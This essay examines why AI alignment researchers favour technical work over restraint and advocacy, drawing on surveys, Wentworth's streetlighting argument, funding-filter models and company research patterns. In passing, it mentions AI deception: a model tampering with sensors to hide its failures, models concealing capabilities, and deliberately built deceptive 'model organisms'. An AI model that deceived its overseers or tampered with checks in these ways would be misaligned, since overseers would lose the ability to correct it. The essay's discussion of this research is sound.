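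The team found the same tendency elsewhere. A new university president asked for suggestions, and of the 651 that would add or remove something, only 11% proposed a removal. In another experiment, some participants had to improve a design and others had to make it worse. Reminding them that they could remove things raised the share who did so from 21% to 48% in the first group and from 28% to 50% in the second. Since people also overlooked removal when trying to make the design worse, they can't just have been assuming that more is better. In a further experiment, giving people more chances to notice that removal was a shortcut raised the share who used it from 49% to 63%.

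Later researchers have mostly replicated the effect, with some variation. The entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful replication, by Fillon and colleagues (2022), in which participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies, with 588 and 751 people in the United States. Participants generally preferred adding, though less strongly when removing was more efficient.

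Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) found more mixed results in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*. They tested 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children aged nine or ten. When asked to make simple grid patterns symmetrical, adults added and removed about equally often. On the Lego task, a bias toward adding appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Most people in that combined group were American, while most of those who only removed bricks were Swedish. The samples were small, so the national difference may not replicate, but the tendency to add clearly depends on the task.

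These experiments might help to explain why few people discussed slowing AI development in 2015, but they don't explain why few people work on it now. The participants overlooked an option and often took it once somebody mentioned it. Alignment researchers have had plenty of reminders since 2022, including Grace's essay and the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Those who still don't work on slowing AI development have usually heard of the idea and have reasons, good or bad, for not working on it.

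The payoffs also differ. One person can remove a brick at no cost and see at once that the roof holds. A pause requires the consent of companies and governments, it may fail, and informed people disagree about whether it would help even if it succeeded. Uhler and colleagues found that people remove more when removal is clearly the better choice, so good evidence weakens the bias in the laboratory. The dispute over a pause is largely about what the evidence shows.

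Restraint may not count as removal, since an international halt would add treaties, inspectors and monitoring equipment. Klotz complains that governments default to adding requirements, and says that American federal regulations are twenty times as long as they were in 1950. If he is right, people who overlook removal would tend to favor AI regulation. The general public also shows this bias, so it gives no reason to expect alignment researchers to differ from anyone else.

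### What engineers learn to leave out

Another possible cause is technical training, which could teach people that political questions are somebody else's job. The sociologist Erin Cech argued in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) that students' interest in public welfare may decline over an engineering degree. She followed 326 students at four universities in Massachusetts, who rated how important they found helping others in need, promoting racial understanding, being active in their community and improving society. Their average rating on a four-point scale fell from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the fourth, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

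Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) repeated this part of her study in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* and found no decline. They surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines between 2015 and 2019. On four nearly identical questions, the average among 278 students went from 2.97 to 2.95, a change well within chance. The students also became more likely to disagree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer.

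Neither result is decisive. Students in the later study volunteered for a survey about ethics, and only 226 of the original 757 completed all three rounds, although those who dropped out had given similar answers at the start. Howland and colleagues also note that the 2016 presidential election and a national debate about race took place during the study and may have kept students' interest up. Still, funders shouldn't treat it as established that engineering degrees reduce people's concern for the public.

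Even if they do, that would be a poor explanation of the alignment field, because most people enter it out of concern for the public. Another of Cech's findings is more relevant to the charge. According to a summary of her work, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, students thought their programmes treated ethical and social issues and the policy implications of engineering as less central than mathematics, science and the advance of knowledge. An engineer with that training might worry a great deal about AI and still assume that writing laws is other people's job. But students' beliefs differed little across the four schools, even though the schools differed in how strongly they emphasised social questions. If teaching shaped those beliefs, we would expect them to differ more.

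Some of the difference may exist before teaching begins. Howland and colleagues cite work by Canney and Bielefeldt, who found that environmental engineering students felt more social responsibility than civil engineering students, who felt more than mechanical engineering students. The gaps were widest among first-year students, which looks more like a selection effect than a result of training. Howland and colleagues also cite a 1993 study by Astin, who found that engineering graduates were more likely than others to be pessimistic about their ability to change society. This pessimism would discourage people from advocacy, but unlike a simple preference for engineering, it is a belief about what works, so evidence of successful campaigns might change it.

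### What alignment researchers say

The most useful survey of the field itself comes from AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, mostly under 30 and about 90% male. The company recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular in the field, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response.

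In 2024, more than 60% of respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." This counts against any version of the hypothesis in which technical researchers reject restraint because they see themselves as builders. Although the typical respondent was working on technical solutions, most doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem in time.

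The sample may not represent the field. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a forum version of the results, one reader who had given up on the questionnaire because it was too long suspected that it had attracted junior people with time to spare. The AE Studio team replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, that about 75% had done it for more than a year, and that their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. That answers part of the objection, but people who read LessWrong and fill in long questionnaires could still be unusually worried about AI.

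If the 60% figure is right for the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count, about 360 of them favour a slowdown, ten times the 35 people who work at PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI. Favouring a slowdown but working on something else is not necessarily a sign of builder bias, since a similar gap exists for almost any political opinion. Far more people favour lower taxes than work for groups that lobby for them. Researchers may think that others are better at campaigning, that campaigning pays badly, or that a slowdown would be wasted unless someone used the time for research. Berg and colleagues did not ask them why they had chosen their jobs.

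A different pair of answers gives the hypothesis more support. Respondents generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". Many of them therefore want AI development to slow down but would not rule out research of their own kind that might speed it up. A taste for building would produce this pattern. Berg and colleagues instead think the respondents believe that AI companies are moving so fast that anything alignment researchers add makes little difference, which also fits the answers. The survey could have distinguished between these explanations by asking respondents whether they would give up such work if they were convinced that it did speed up AI development.

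Opinions on a pause also seem to follow political values. Berg and colleagues trained a simple classifier that predicted respondents' views from their personality and moral values better than chance. For support of a pause, the most informative predictor was a person's score on valuing individual liberty. But the questionnaire did not measure whether people think of themselves as builders, so the classifier could not have detected even a large effect of builder identity.

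Of the technical research directions, the same respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. If the main attraction were making minds out of mathematics, we would expect theory to rate higher. Interpretability researchers and evaluators mostly study systems that other people have built. Berg and colleagues suspect that these topics are popular because progress on them is tangible, measurable and prestigious, which resembles the researcher John Wentworth's account of people flinching from hard problems. This explanation is not a survey finding, and it supports AE Studio's own strategy of pursuing neglected approaches.

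The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covered a wider range of work. Participants were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research, so the non-technical option they liked was still research. Asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, participants often named ignoring policy as a route to safety and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. Those who gave the second answer had considered restraint and rejected at least one version of it. There was no consensus on any of these points.

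More recent evidence counts more strongly against the hypothesis. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees which areas most needed significantly more resources. Each could choose up to three of 14. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three areas at random, about 21% would have chosen it.

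Some readers objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, had not fully represented other groups such as the circles around MIRI and PauseAI, and had circulated essays that may have influenced the answers. But inviting more people from PauseAI would hardly have lowered the vote for advocacy. A bigger problem is that the organisers asked what the field needed, while the hypothesis is about what people choose to do. The head of a research lab can sincerely believe that the field needs more lobbyists and still hire another engineer. Even so, the poll makes it hard to argue that an attachment to building leads the field's leaders to undervalue advocacy.

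Applications to training programmes are closer to real choices. A comment on the forum version of the AE Studio results gave figures for 719 applicants to MATS, the research training programme, in two rounds from 2024. Interest in interpretability was the most male-dominated, and interest in governance was the most female-dominated. The commenter suggested that this is because men are about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, while women are about 60% of those in the humanities. If that is right, people tend to apply for work that resembles what they have already studied. A taste for building could produce this pattern, but so could people applying for jobs they can do.

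Other surveys are less informative on this point. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research by importance and tractability, but all 105 were technical, so respondents could not rate limits on AI above building systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers AI experts more broadly and finds that many have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Their unfamiliarity could keep them from choosing restraint even if identity played no part.

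### A direct test

No published study appears to test the claim directly. It would not be hard to design one in which researchers choose between pairs of projects that differ only in whether they aim to build a system or establish a limit.

For example, four engineers might spend a year learning to detect when a model conceals what it can do. One version of the project produces a monitor that lets a company release the model safely. The other produces a test that a regulator uses to block the release of models that fail. Both versions have the same budget, code, salaries, publication prospects and chance that the method works. Respondents say which version they would rather join. If the kind of product doesn't matter to them, about half should choose each.

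Other pairs of options would isolate two more of the contrasts in the charge. Respondents could choose between writing software to limit AI and drafting a treaty to limit it, or between studying a proposed law and campaigning for it.

A respondent might also choose the monitor because they think regulators ignore test results. To separate this belief from a taste for building, the experimenters could give half the respondents good evidence that a regulator had acted on earlier tests. People who chose the monitor because of the belief should then switch more often, while people who simply like making products should not. The evidence would have to be true, so that the experimenters don't mislead respondents.

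To test whether identity predicts these choices, the experimenters would ask respondents some weeks earlier how central making things is to their identity. If self-described makers don't choose the system more often than others with similar skills and beliefs, that would be evidence against the first claim in the charge. The preference may be real but not specific to alignment research if governance researchers and engineers outside AI safety show it too.

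The study need not be large. If 60% of choices favoured the system, about 195 independent choices would detect the preference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a preference of 55% would take about 780. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the experimenters would need more choices than these figures. They could collect 1,500 by asking 150 researchers to make ten choices each.

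Hypothetical choices don't commit people to anything, so a training programme could also test a real one. It would write two accurate descriptions of the same project, one stressing the tool and the other stressing the limit the tool would help enforce, and show each prospective applicant one of them at random. Comparing the number of applications for each version would show whether the description affected what people were willing to spend a year on.

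*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests asking employees of leading AI companies whether they would stop advancing AI for some months if enough of their peers promised to do the same. This would test their willingness to make a larger sacrifice, but they could work on AI safety in the meantime, so someone with a strong preference for building could sign and keep building. Others might refuse because they fear losing their jobs or visas. Matched projects avoid both problems, and at AE Studio's rate of $40 a response, surveying 150 researchers would cost $6,000.

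## Tracing which projects survive

If funders renew people who have results to show, and some problems yield results much sooner than others, the field could shift toward the quicker problems whatever its members prefer. The best-known argument that this selection has happened in alignment is John Wentworth's LessWrong post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024).

### Alice, Bob, Sam and Carol

Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared problems and methods and then progress much faster. In a December 2024 post, he wrote that he had given up on that. He thought most of the field was working where progress was easiest instead of on the problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He linked to older essays that argued for this view and used the post to try to explain how the field had ended up this way.

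In his story, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees and get short grants or places on a training programme. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob takes up debate, in which models argue in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Alternatively, she carries on until she burns out or funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob has small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has finished something, even though it is hard to measure how much his work improves humanity's chances.

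Wentworth added a special case for companies. In it, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to human-level AI and needs a safety strategy, either for political cover or because he is worried. He consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views can just about be read as permitting it. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than Paul's own. Unlike the funders in the Alice and Bob case, Sam wants a particular answer.

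Wentworth thought selection explained most of the pattern but not all of it, since many newcomers turn to easy problems before any funder has judged them. Carol starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that a model could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its failures and keep people from training it to avoid them. She wonders whether one could manage without trustworthy sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that her work will help near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thought, she never asks whether the easier work helps, because her friends treat it as useful.

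Like the reluctance Grace inferred from people's shifting objections, the flinch is hard to verify, because someone with a good reason to prefer the easier problem would behave like Carol. One commenter doubted that it happens much, since people in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier researchers had said openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends. But researchers who say this are making a deliberate choice for practical reasons, which is different from flinching.

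None of these characters loves building. Alice leaves technical research for governance, so in her case the filter makes the field slightly less technical. Wentworth accused activists as well as researchers of searching under the streetlight. His post is about easy and hard problems, and he did not claim that alignment researchers prefer making things to restraining them, so people who cite it as evidence of that preference are misciting it.

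### What his critics said

A year later, in LessWrong's review of 2024 posts, one user gave the postmortem minus four points and another gave it plus four. The first wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was "correct prioritization by tractability", and that most of the post was a complaint that the average researcher did not share Wentworth's taste for physics-like approaches, but accepted that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. The second found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem.

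Wentworth had written that, under his selection model, the easy things might be the right things. So he and the critic could agree on how the filter works and still disagree about whether it does harm.

A related reply was that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano, on whom Wentworth's Paul is evidently based, published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. If most people's idea of the core problem is wrong, many of those who refuse to flinch will spend years on something irrelevant or impossible. The commenter guessed that sticking with failing plans had historically harmed the field about as much as streetlighting, and on that view a funder who stops paying Alice is helping her.

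Wentworth's account of recruitment is less well supported. He blamed effective altruism clubs at universities, which he thought had filled the field with ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lacked the skill to make progress on the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. MATS replied that only about 20% of its participants in the previous four or so rounds had been undergraduates. About half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups came sixth among its sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. These figures undermine his account of who enters the field but do little to weaken the selection model, because a 35-year-old professional who spends six months on an intractable problem will also have nothing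 to show for it.

In the discussion, Wentworth also made an exception for interpretability. A commenter had compared it with early work on large language models, which many academics had dismissed as a shallow trick. Wentworth agreed that most interpretability research was poor, but did not think the field was rewarding the wrong work there to the same degree. He said interpretability would plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as seemed to be left. About a fifth of the technical staff in McAleese's table work at interpretability organisations, so the complaint that technical researchers avoid what matters applies to much less of the field than the post suggests.

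Another commenter instead attributed the shortage of people working on the hard problems to MIRI giving up on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason. MIRI had pioneered the approach, so when it gave up, the commenter said, many people concluded that nobody could make it work. That could explain some of the decline in foundational work in the genealogy dataset even if funders had renewed everyone's funding.

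The testimony for the selection model is thin but direct. One person described several months-long attempts at the hard version of the problem, isolated and without funding, each of which ended in burnout. A junior researcher said that short grants had kept them grinding out papers for longer than was sensible, because the next application needed visible progress. A few such reports show that the filter exists, but not how much of the field's makeup it explains.

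### A hundred researchers and two rounds of funding

A hypothetical example shows how strong such a filter could be. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and every funder applies the same rule to all of them, renewing only those who produce something visible in each round. In each round, 5% of those on hard problems and 70% of those on easy ones do so. After one round, an average of 2.5 people remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones, a ratio of 14 to 1. After two rounds, the averages are 0.125 and 24.5, or 196 to 1, and there is an 88% chance that nobody is left on a hard problem.

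Real fields also take in new people. If fifty more start on each kind of problem every round, the numbers settle at about 53 people on hard problems and 167 on easy ones, or 3.2 to 1. But most of the 53 have only just arrived. Among people whose grants funders have renewed at least once, fewer than 3 work on hard problems and 117 on easy ones, which is 44 to 1. The experienced people who train newcomers and advise on grants would therefore almost all be people who work on easy problems.

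A headcount can't distinguish this field from one in which people simply prefer easy problems. If 76% of newcomers chose easy problems and funders renewed easy and hard projects at the same rate, the overall ratio would also be 3.2 to 1. The difference would show up only when people were sorted by experience. The filter produces an even split among newcomers and a 44 to 1 split among veterans, while the preference produces a 3.2 to 1 split in both groups. A funder could make this comparison with old application files. However, newcomers who know what gets renewed may choose easy problems from the start, which would make the filter's effect look like a preference.

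The argument about tractability depends on how much results on hard and easy problems are worth, and on how likely the hard problems are to be solved. In the first round, the fifty people on hard problems produce 2.5 results and the fifty on easy ones produce 35. The two groups do equal good if a result on a hard problem is worth 14 results on easy ones. Wentworth thinks the easy results do nothing for humanity's survival, so for him any real progress on a hard problem is worth more than 14 of them. His critics think many of the easy results are useful, or that the true chance of solving the hard problems is far below 5%.

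Even a funder who sides with the critics should not read a missing result the same way for both groups. Suppose one in ten people working on hard problems is able, and each able person has an even chance of a result each round, which gives the 5% average. After a round without a result, the chance that a person is able drops from 10% to about 5%. Now suppose that 80% of the people working on easy problems are able and get a result seven times in eight, which gives the 70% average. A round without a result lowers that chance from 80% to 33%. Failure on a hard problem therefore halves the odds that someone is able, while failure on an easy one divides them by eight. A rule that treats the two failures alike drops many people about whom the funder has learned very little.

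### Campaigns whose success is a quiet year

Restraint may fail this filter too. A successful campaign for restraint often prevents something, such as the release of a dangerous model or the start of a training run. Funders would have to work out whether it would have happened without the campaign.

Suppose a group's work halves the yearly chance of a disastrous release from 10% to 5%, and a funder begins with even odds that the group is effective. A year without a disaster is 95% likely if the group is effective and 90% likely if it is useless, so after one such year the funder should be 51% confident that the group is effective. After ten, the funder should be 63% confident. Halving the risk would be an extraordinary achievement, yet a careful funder with no other evidence would still be close to undecided after a decade. Bob could show that he had produced something by sending the funder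 a paper, which would take an afternoon at most.

Advocates do have other things to show, such as an amended bill, an open letter with a thousand signatures or a list of meetings with congressional staff, and in that respect they are often better placed than Alice. A filter on visible output would therefore favour some advocates over others, and we would expect more public letters and fewer people working privately to talk ministries out of bad ideas. The filter also can't be the only reason advocacy is small, because Green-Lowe's group had plenty of briefings to report and most institutional donors still turned it down.

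The non-technical share of the field has also grown since 2022, even on a cautious reading of McAleese's figures. If visible output alone determined which projects survive, and technical work always produced more of it, that share should have shrunk.

### Risky chemistry

Sociologists of science have studied the choice between safe and risky problems with far more data than anyone has on alignment. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013 preprint, published 2015) built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals once an article had mentioned both. Later articles could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that nobody had studied before.

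From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in published articles repeated known ones. Another 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

Chemists may take more risks than the database shows, because it contains only projects that led to a publication, and Foster and colleagues point out that risky projects probably fail more often. If attempts at new links and new chemicals were published one-sixth as often as repeats, the same published record would mean that chemists had attempted both equally often. If they were published half as often, about a quarter of attempts would have been novel. The real rate is unknown because there is no database of abandoned experiments.

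Foster and colleagues found that articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who cares only about expected citations should try for a new link if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a repeat (8.38 divided by 11.00), and for a new chemical if it is at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often. The safe choice therefore usually brings more expected citations, and a scientist could make it every year without preferring that kind of work.

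Foster and colleagues also wanted to explain why anybody takes risks at all. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists, and the team concluded that some people gamble for exceptional recognition. This is a reason not to assume that filters work in only one direction. A field with a few large rewards for hard problems would keep more people working on those problems than one would expect from its ordinary grants.

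### The price of changing field

People who would like to move to neglected work face another obstacle besides their self-image. Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that research has less impact the further scientists move from their previous work, which they call the pivot penalty. This gives machine learning researchers who are worried about AI a reason to stay in machine learning, and lawyers a reason to stay in law. It is also a problem for Wentworth's proposal to recruit physicists, who would be making a big pivot.

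In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised its data but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. If recognition for work in a new area arrives late, counting it early will make the move look worse than it was.

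Part of the penalty comes before a career begins. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who apply for a PhD outside their original discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. They have little reputation or network to lose at that stage, so the cause may be a lack of training in the new field or doubts about whether they fit. A reference letter from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. The applicants from other disciplines who got in were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the admissions committees may have been partly right. An engineer who applies to a policy institute may meet the same doubts, and a reference from a known policy researcher might help in the same way, though nobody seems to have checked this for AI safety.

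Staying with the same line of work also has disadvantages when a field changes quickly. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning became dominant. For each year to 2022, they scored how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2012, with the full set of controls, a score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year at those conferences, but a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. Before deep learning, the score had no clear association with citations.

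These are correlations, and the score exists only for people who were still publishing at the two conferences, although Bao and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they checked for this. They also found that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly. Funders can count papers sooner than citations, but counting papers would have favoured researchers who stayed with their old topics, while citations would have favoured those who moved. Alignment research has been through a similar upheaval as language models replaced the hypothetical systems of its early theory, so rewarding steady output could now be keeping people on questions that matter less than they did.

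Bao and colleagues also cite earlier studies of peer review, which found that grant panels tend to mark down novel proposals while journals can reward novel papers. If that holds for AI safety, novel projects are lost at the funding stage, before they produce any output to judge.

AI tools may strengthen the filter. *Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, which funds research on foundational questions in physics, describes a study that James Evans and others published in *Nature* in January 2026. The study used a language model to search 41 million papers for signs of AI assistance. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as others and advanced faster in their careers, but the tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas. If such tools raised the chance of a visible result on an easy problem from 70% to 90% and left hard problems at 5%, the ratio of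 easy to hard work in the example with a steady supply of newcomers would rise from 3.2:1 to 9.5:1. The assumption about hard problems may already be out of date, because the study covers past papers and newer systems are much better at difficult theoretical work.

### What AI companies choose to study

Like grantmakers, companies filter projects. They employ many of the field's technical researchers and can decide what gets done without waiting to see who has results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the papers into eleven lines of research and considers how each would affect a company's reputation, dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

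| Line of research | Papers | A commercial attraction or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Impresses technical recruits and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators, but a failed test looks bad |
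| Power-seeking | 3 | Remedies could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable, though some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Pays off late and may mean abandoning deep learning |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Could help companies comply with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | May encourage regulation and legal claims |
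| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Makes it unclear whom to blame for a failure |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Has little publicity value |

The top four lines account for 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback is the clearest case of commercial pull. Researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, and it turned out to make models much better at doing what users ask. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to focus on the versions they could use immediately and to neglect slower ones such as debate. In Wentworth's story, by contrast, debate is the easy problem that keeps Bob employed. Whether a problem counts as easy evidently depends on how soon its funder wants a return.

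Interpretability fits this pattern less well. It came second, even though Delaney and colleagues thought its effect on a company's reputation was probably weak outside technical circles and its economic benefits indirect. Anthropic produced roughly two-thirds of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain this better than incentives do. One company's enthusiasm can therefore change the totals noticeably. This is the best sign in the data that taste matters, although a taste for understanding models is not quite the same as a taste for making them.

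The single paper on model organisms is more suggestive of restraint. In this research, people deliberately build a small misaligned model, for example one that deceives its users, to learn how such behaviour arises and whether safety training removes it. A convincing demonstration would give regulators a reason to act, and a company that knew of a danger might more easily lose a negligence case. Like Sam, the company has plans that some findings would hurt. Delaney and colleagues were similarly worried that companies might design evaluations that are too easy to pass. They recommended that governments and philanthropists consider supporting evaluations however much the companies spend on them.

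Selective publication also distorts these counts. A company may withhold robustness research so that attackers can't learn from it, or withhold a method that would help competitors. The search also missed some published work. It found no papers on the safety of interacting systems, even though DeepMind had a team on multi-agent problems and had published a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. One of the missed papers lacked the right keywords in its title. The lower rows contain so few papers that two or three omissions could change their order.

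Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning after 2024. They thought model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would probably stay neglected unless somebody else paid for them, although Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might continue that work anyway. A philanthropist who took that advice would fund three more lines of technical research. The grants would look like those of a funder who prefers building, but they would be made because companies had no commercial motive to do the work.

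## Examining prestige and career ladders

Funders and companies can only choose among the people who apply, and status affects who applies. Newcomers to a field look for signs of what counts as doing well, and the first sign they see is which applicants training programmes accept. Employers then treat a place on a programme as evidence of commitment, and the next year's newcomers see who got hired and try to follow the same path. A field can drift toward one kind of work in this way even if nobody intends it or prefers building.

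The employers may be behaving reasonably. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of applicants are committed to reducing the risks of AI. Among researchers, 40% of the committed and 5% of the uncommitted have completed a fellowship (a paid or unpaid training placement). An employer who sees a fellowship on a researcher's application can then be 77% confident that the researcher is committed. A lobbyist who applies had no fellowship available to her, so the employer can be only 30% confident that she is committed. An employer with no prejudice against lobbyists could still choose the researcher for a job that the lobbyist would do better.

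### Clay's argument about the pipeline

In August 2025 Christopher Clay argued that the AI safety field had a career ladder for researchers but almost nothing for anyone else. He had finished a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying to others without success. After about 30 hours of research and many conversations, he counted over 20 full-time fellowships but knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers. He classed people who study governance as researchers. The research fellowships accepted fewer than 5% of applicants, and the other three each accepted at most 2%.

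Those acceptance rates count against the idea that people avoid non-research work because they dislike it. Far more people applied than there were places, although Clay did not say how many of them were good candidates.

He contrasted the programmes with a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for. But they had the whole movement in mind, which also works on global health and animal welfare. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, points out that it is unclear how far such answers apply to AI safety.

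Clay thought the research ladder did harm in three ways. It filters out people who would be good at other work, since many people now in policy, advocacy or management first had to enter the field as researchers. Newcomers also learn from it that research is the approved route, so thousands apply to fellowships each year while very few write to organisations to propose other work. Finally, it affects hiring for non-research jobs. Clay imagined two candidates for a senior management post. One did MATS, became a researcher and rose to manage other researchers. The other took an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. He expected many employers to see the first as more committed, even if the second had given up evenings to run an AI safety group.

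He guessed that someone at the 94th percentile for research, who would just miss a fellowship, might well be at the 99th for advocacy or government work. How often that happens depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. Suppose both follow a bell curve, the correlation is 0.3, and fellowships take exactly the best 5% of applicants by research skill. The fellows' average advocacy skill would be at about the 73rd percentile, compared with about the 98th if a programme took the best 5% by advocacy skill. Even with a correlation of 0.7, choosing by research skill would reach only about the 93rd. Real selection is much less accurate, which would shrink the difference, but an advocacy group that recruits from research fellowships is probably missing many talented people.

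### Replies from people who hire

One reader who had done a lot of hiring disputed Clay's account of status. He thought leadership and strategy probably had the highest status in the safety community, and that government and policy expertise ranked fairly high too. He thought management and communications had lower status than the survey suggested they should, because technical people underestimated them. He added that plenty of effort already went into training people for policy, but that nobody was training strategists because nobody knew how.

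He would choose the former researcher if Clay's two candidates were the only options. He had taught technical staff to be adequate managers before, but could not give the MBA enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, writing that organisations can teach technical people to lead by gradually giving them more responsibility, whereas people without mathematics would need years of study that many of them find distressing. The mathematician had once taught such a group at an effective altruism organisation, and every student dropped out.

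One failed class is weak evidence, but the general argument is plausible for a team whose leader must choose between research projects. It is much less plausible for a campaign. The director of an advocacy group has to judge which legislators might change their minds and what a compromise would give up, and an engineer is no better prepared to learn that than anyone else. An employer who sensibly uses this rule to hire research leaders doesn't have the same reason to use it for advocacy directors.

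The experienced hirer also doubted that employers demand much proof of commitment. He had hired at least four people who looked less attached to effective altruism than either of Clay's candidates. But he conceded that employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. He thought he would plausibly have missed two or three of those four people if whoever read the applications had not understood what made them stand out. That supports Clay's argument about familiar credentials, although the hirer disagreed with him about status.

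### Researchers above founders

Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, argued in November 2025 that AI safety gives founders and field-builders less status than researchers and prolific writers. He acknowledged that he has an interest in the claim, since he is both a founder and a field-builder, and that he had less evidence than he would like.

In Kidd's account, researchers tend to get more respect, higher pay and easier access to good offices and advisers, so ambitious people do research instead of starting organisations. The founders people admire, such as Beth Barnes of METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, mostly do research-heavy jobs. Kidd traced this to the movements that made AI safety popular, whose own founders were largely academics and technology workers rather than organisers. Members of these movements admired "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, more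 than "king power", such as raising an army of researchers. He also thought that people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious and sceptical, while founders need to tolerate risk.

Kidd wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times as large within eight years. Applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year from prospective fellows and 2.2-fold from mentors, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold, a rate that would make it about six times as large after eight years. He concluded that the field was short of organisations and training programmes that could take people in, and proposed more interviews with founders, fuller career guides and grants for new organisations.

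Readers raised several objections. One suggested that the obvious examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, who have high status. Another thought that founding an organisation already carried high status if it seemed to be going well, and that encouraging junior people to try it was a mistake because founders have to make hard judgements with no mentor and little feedback. This reader struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one very experienced founder.

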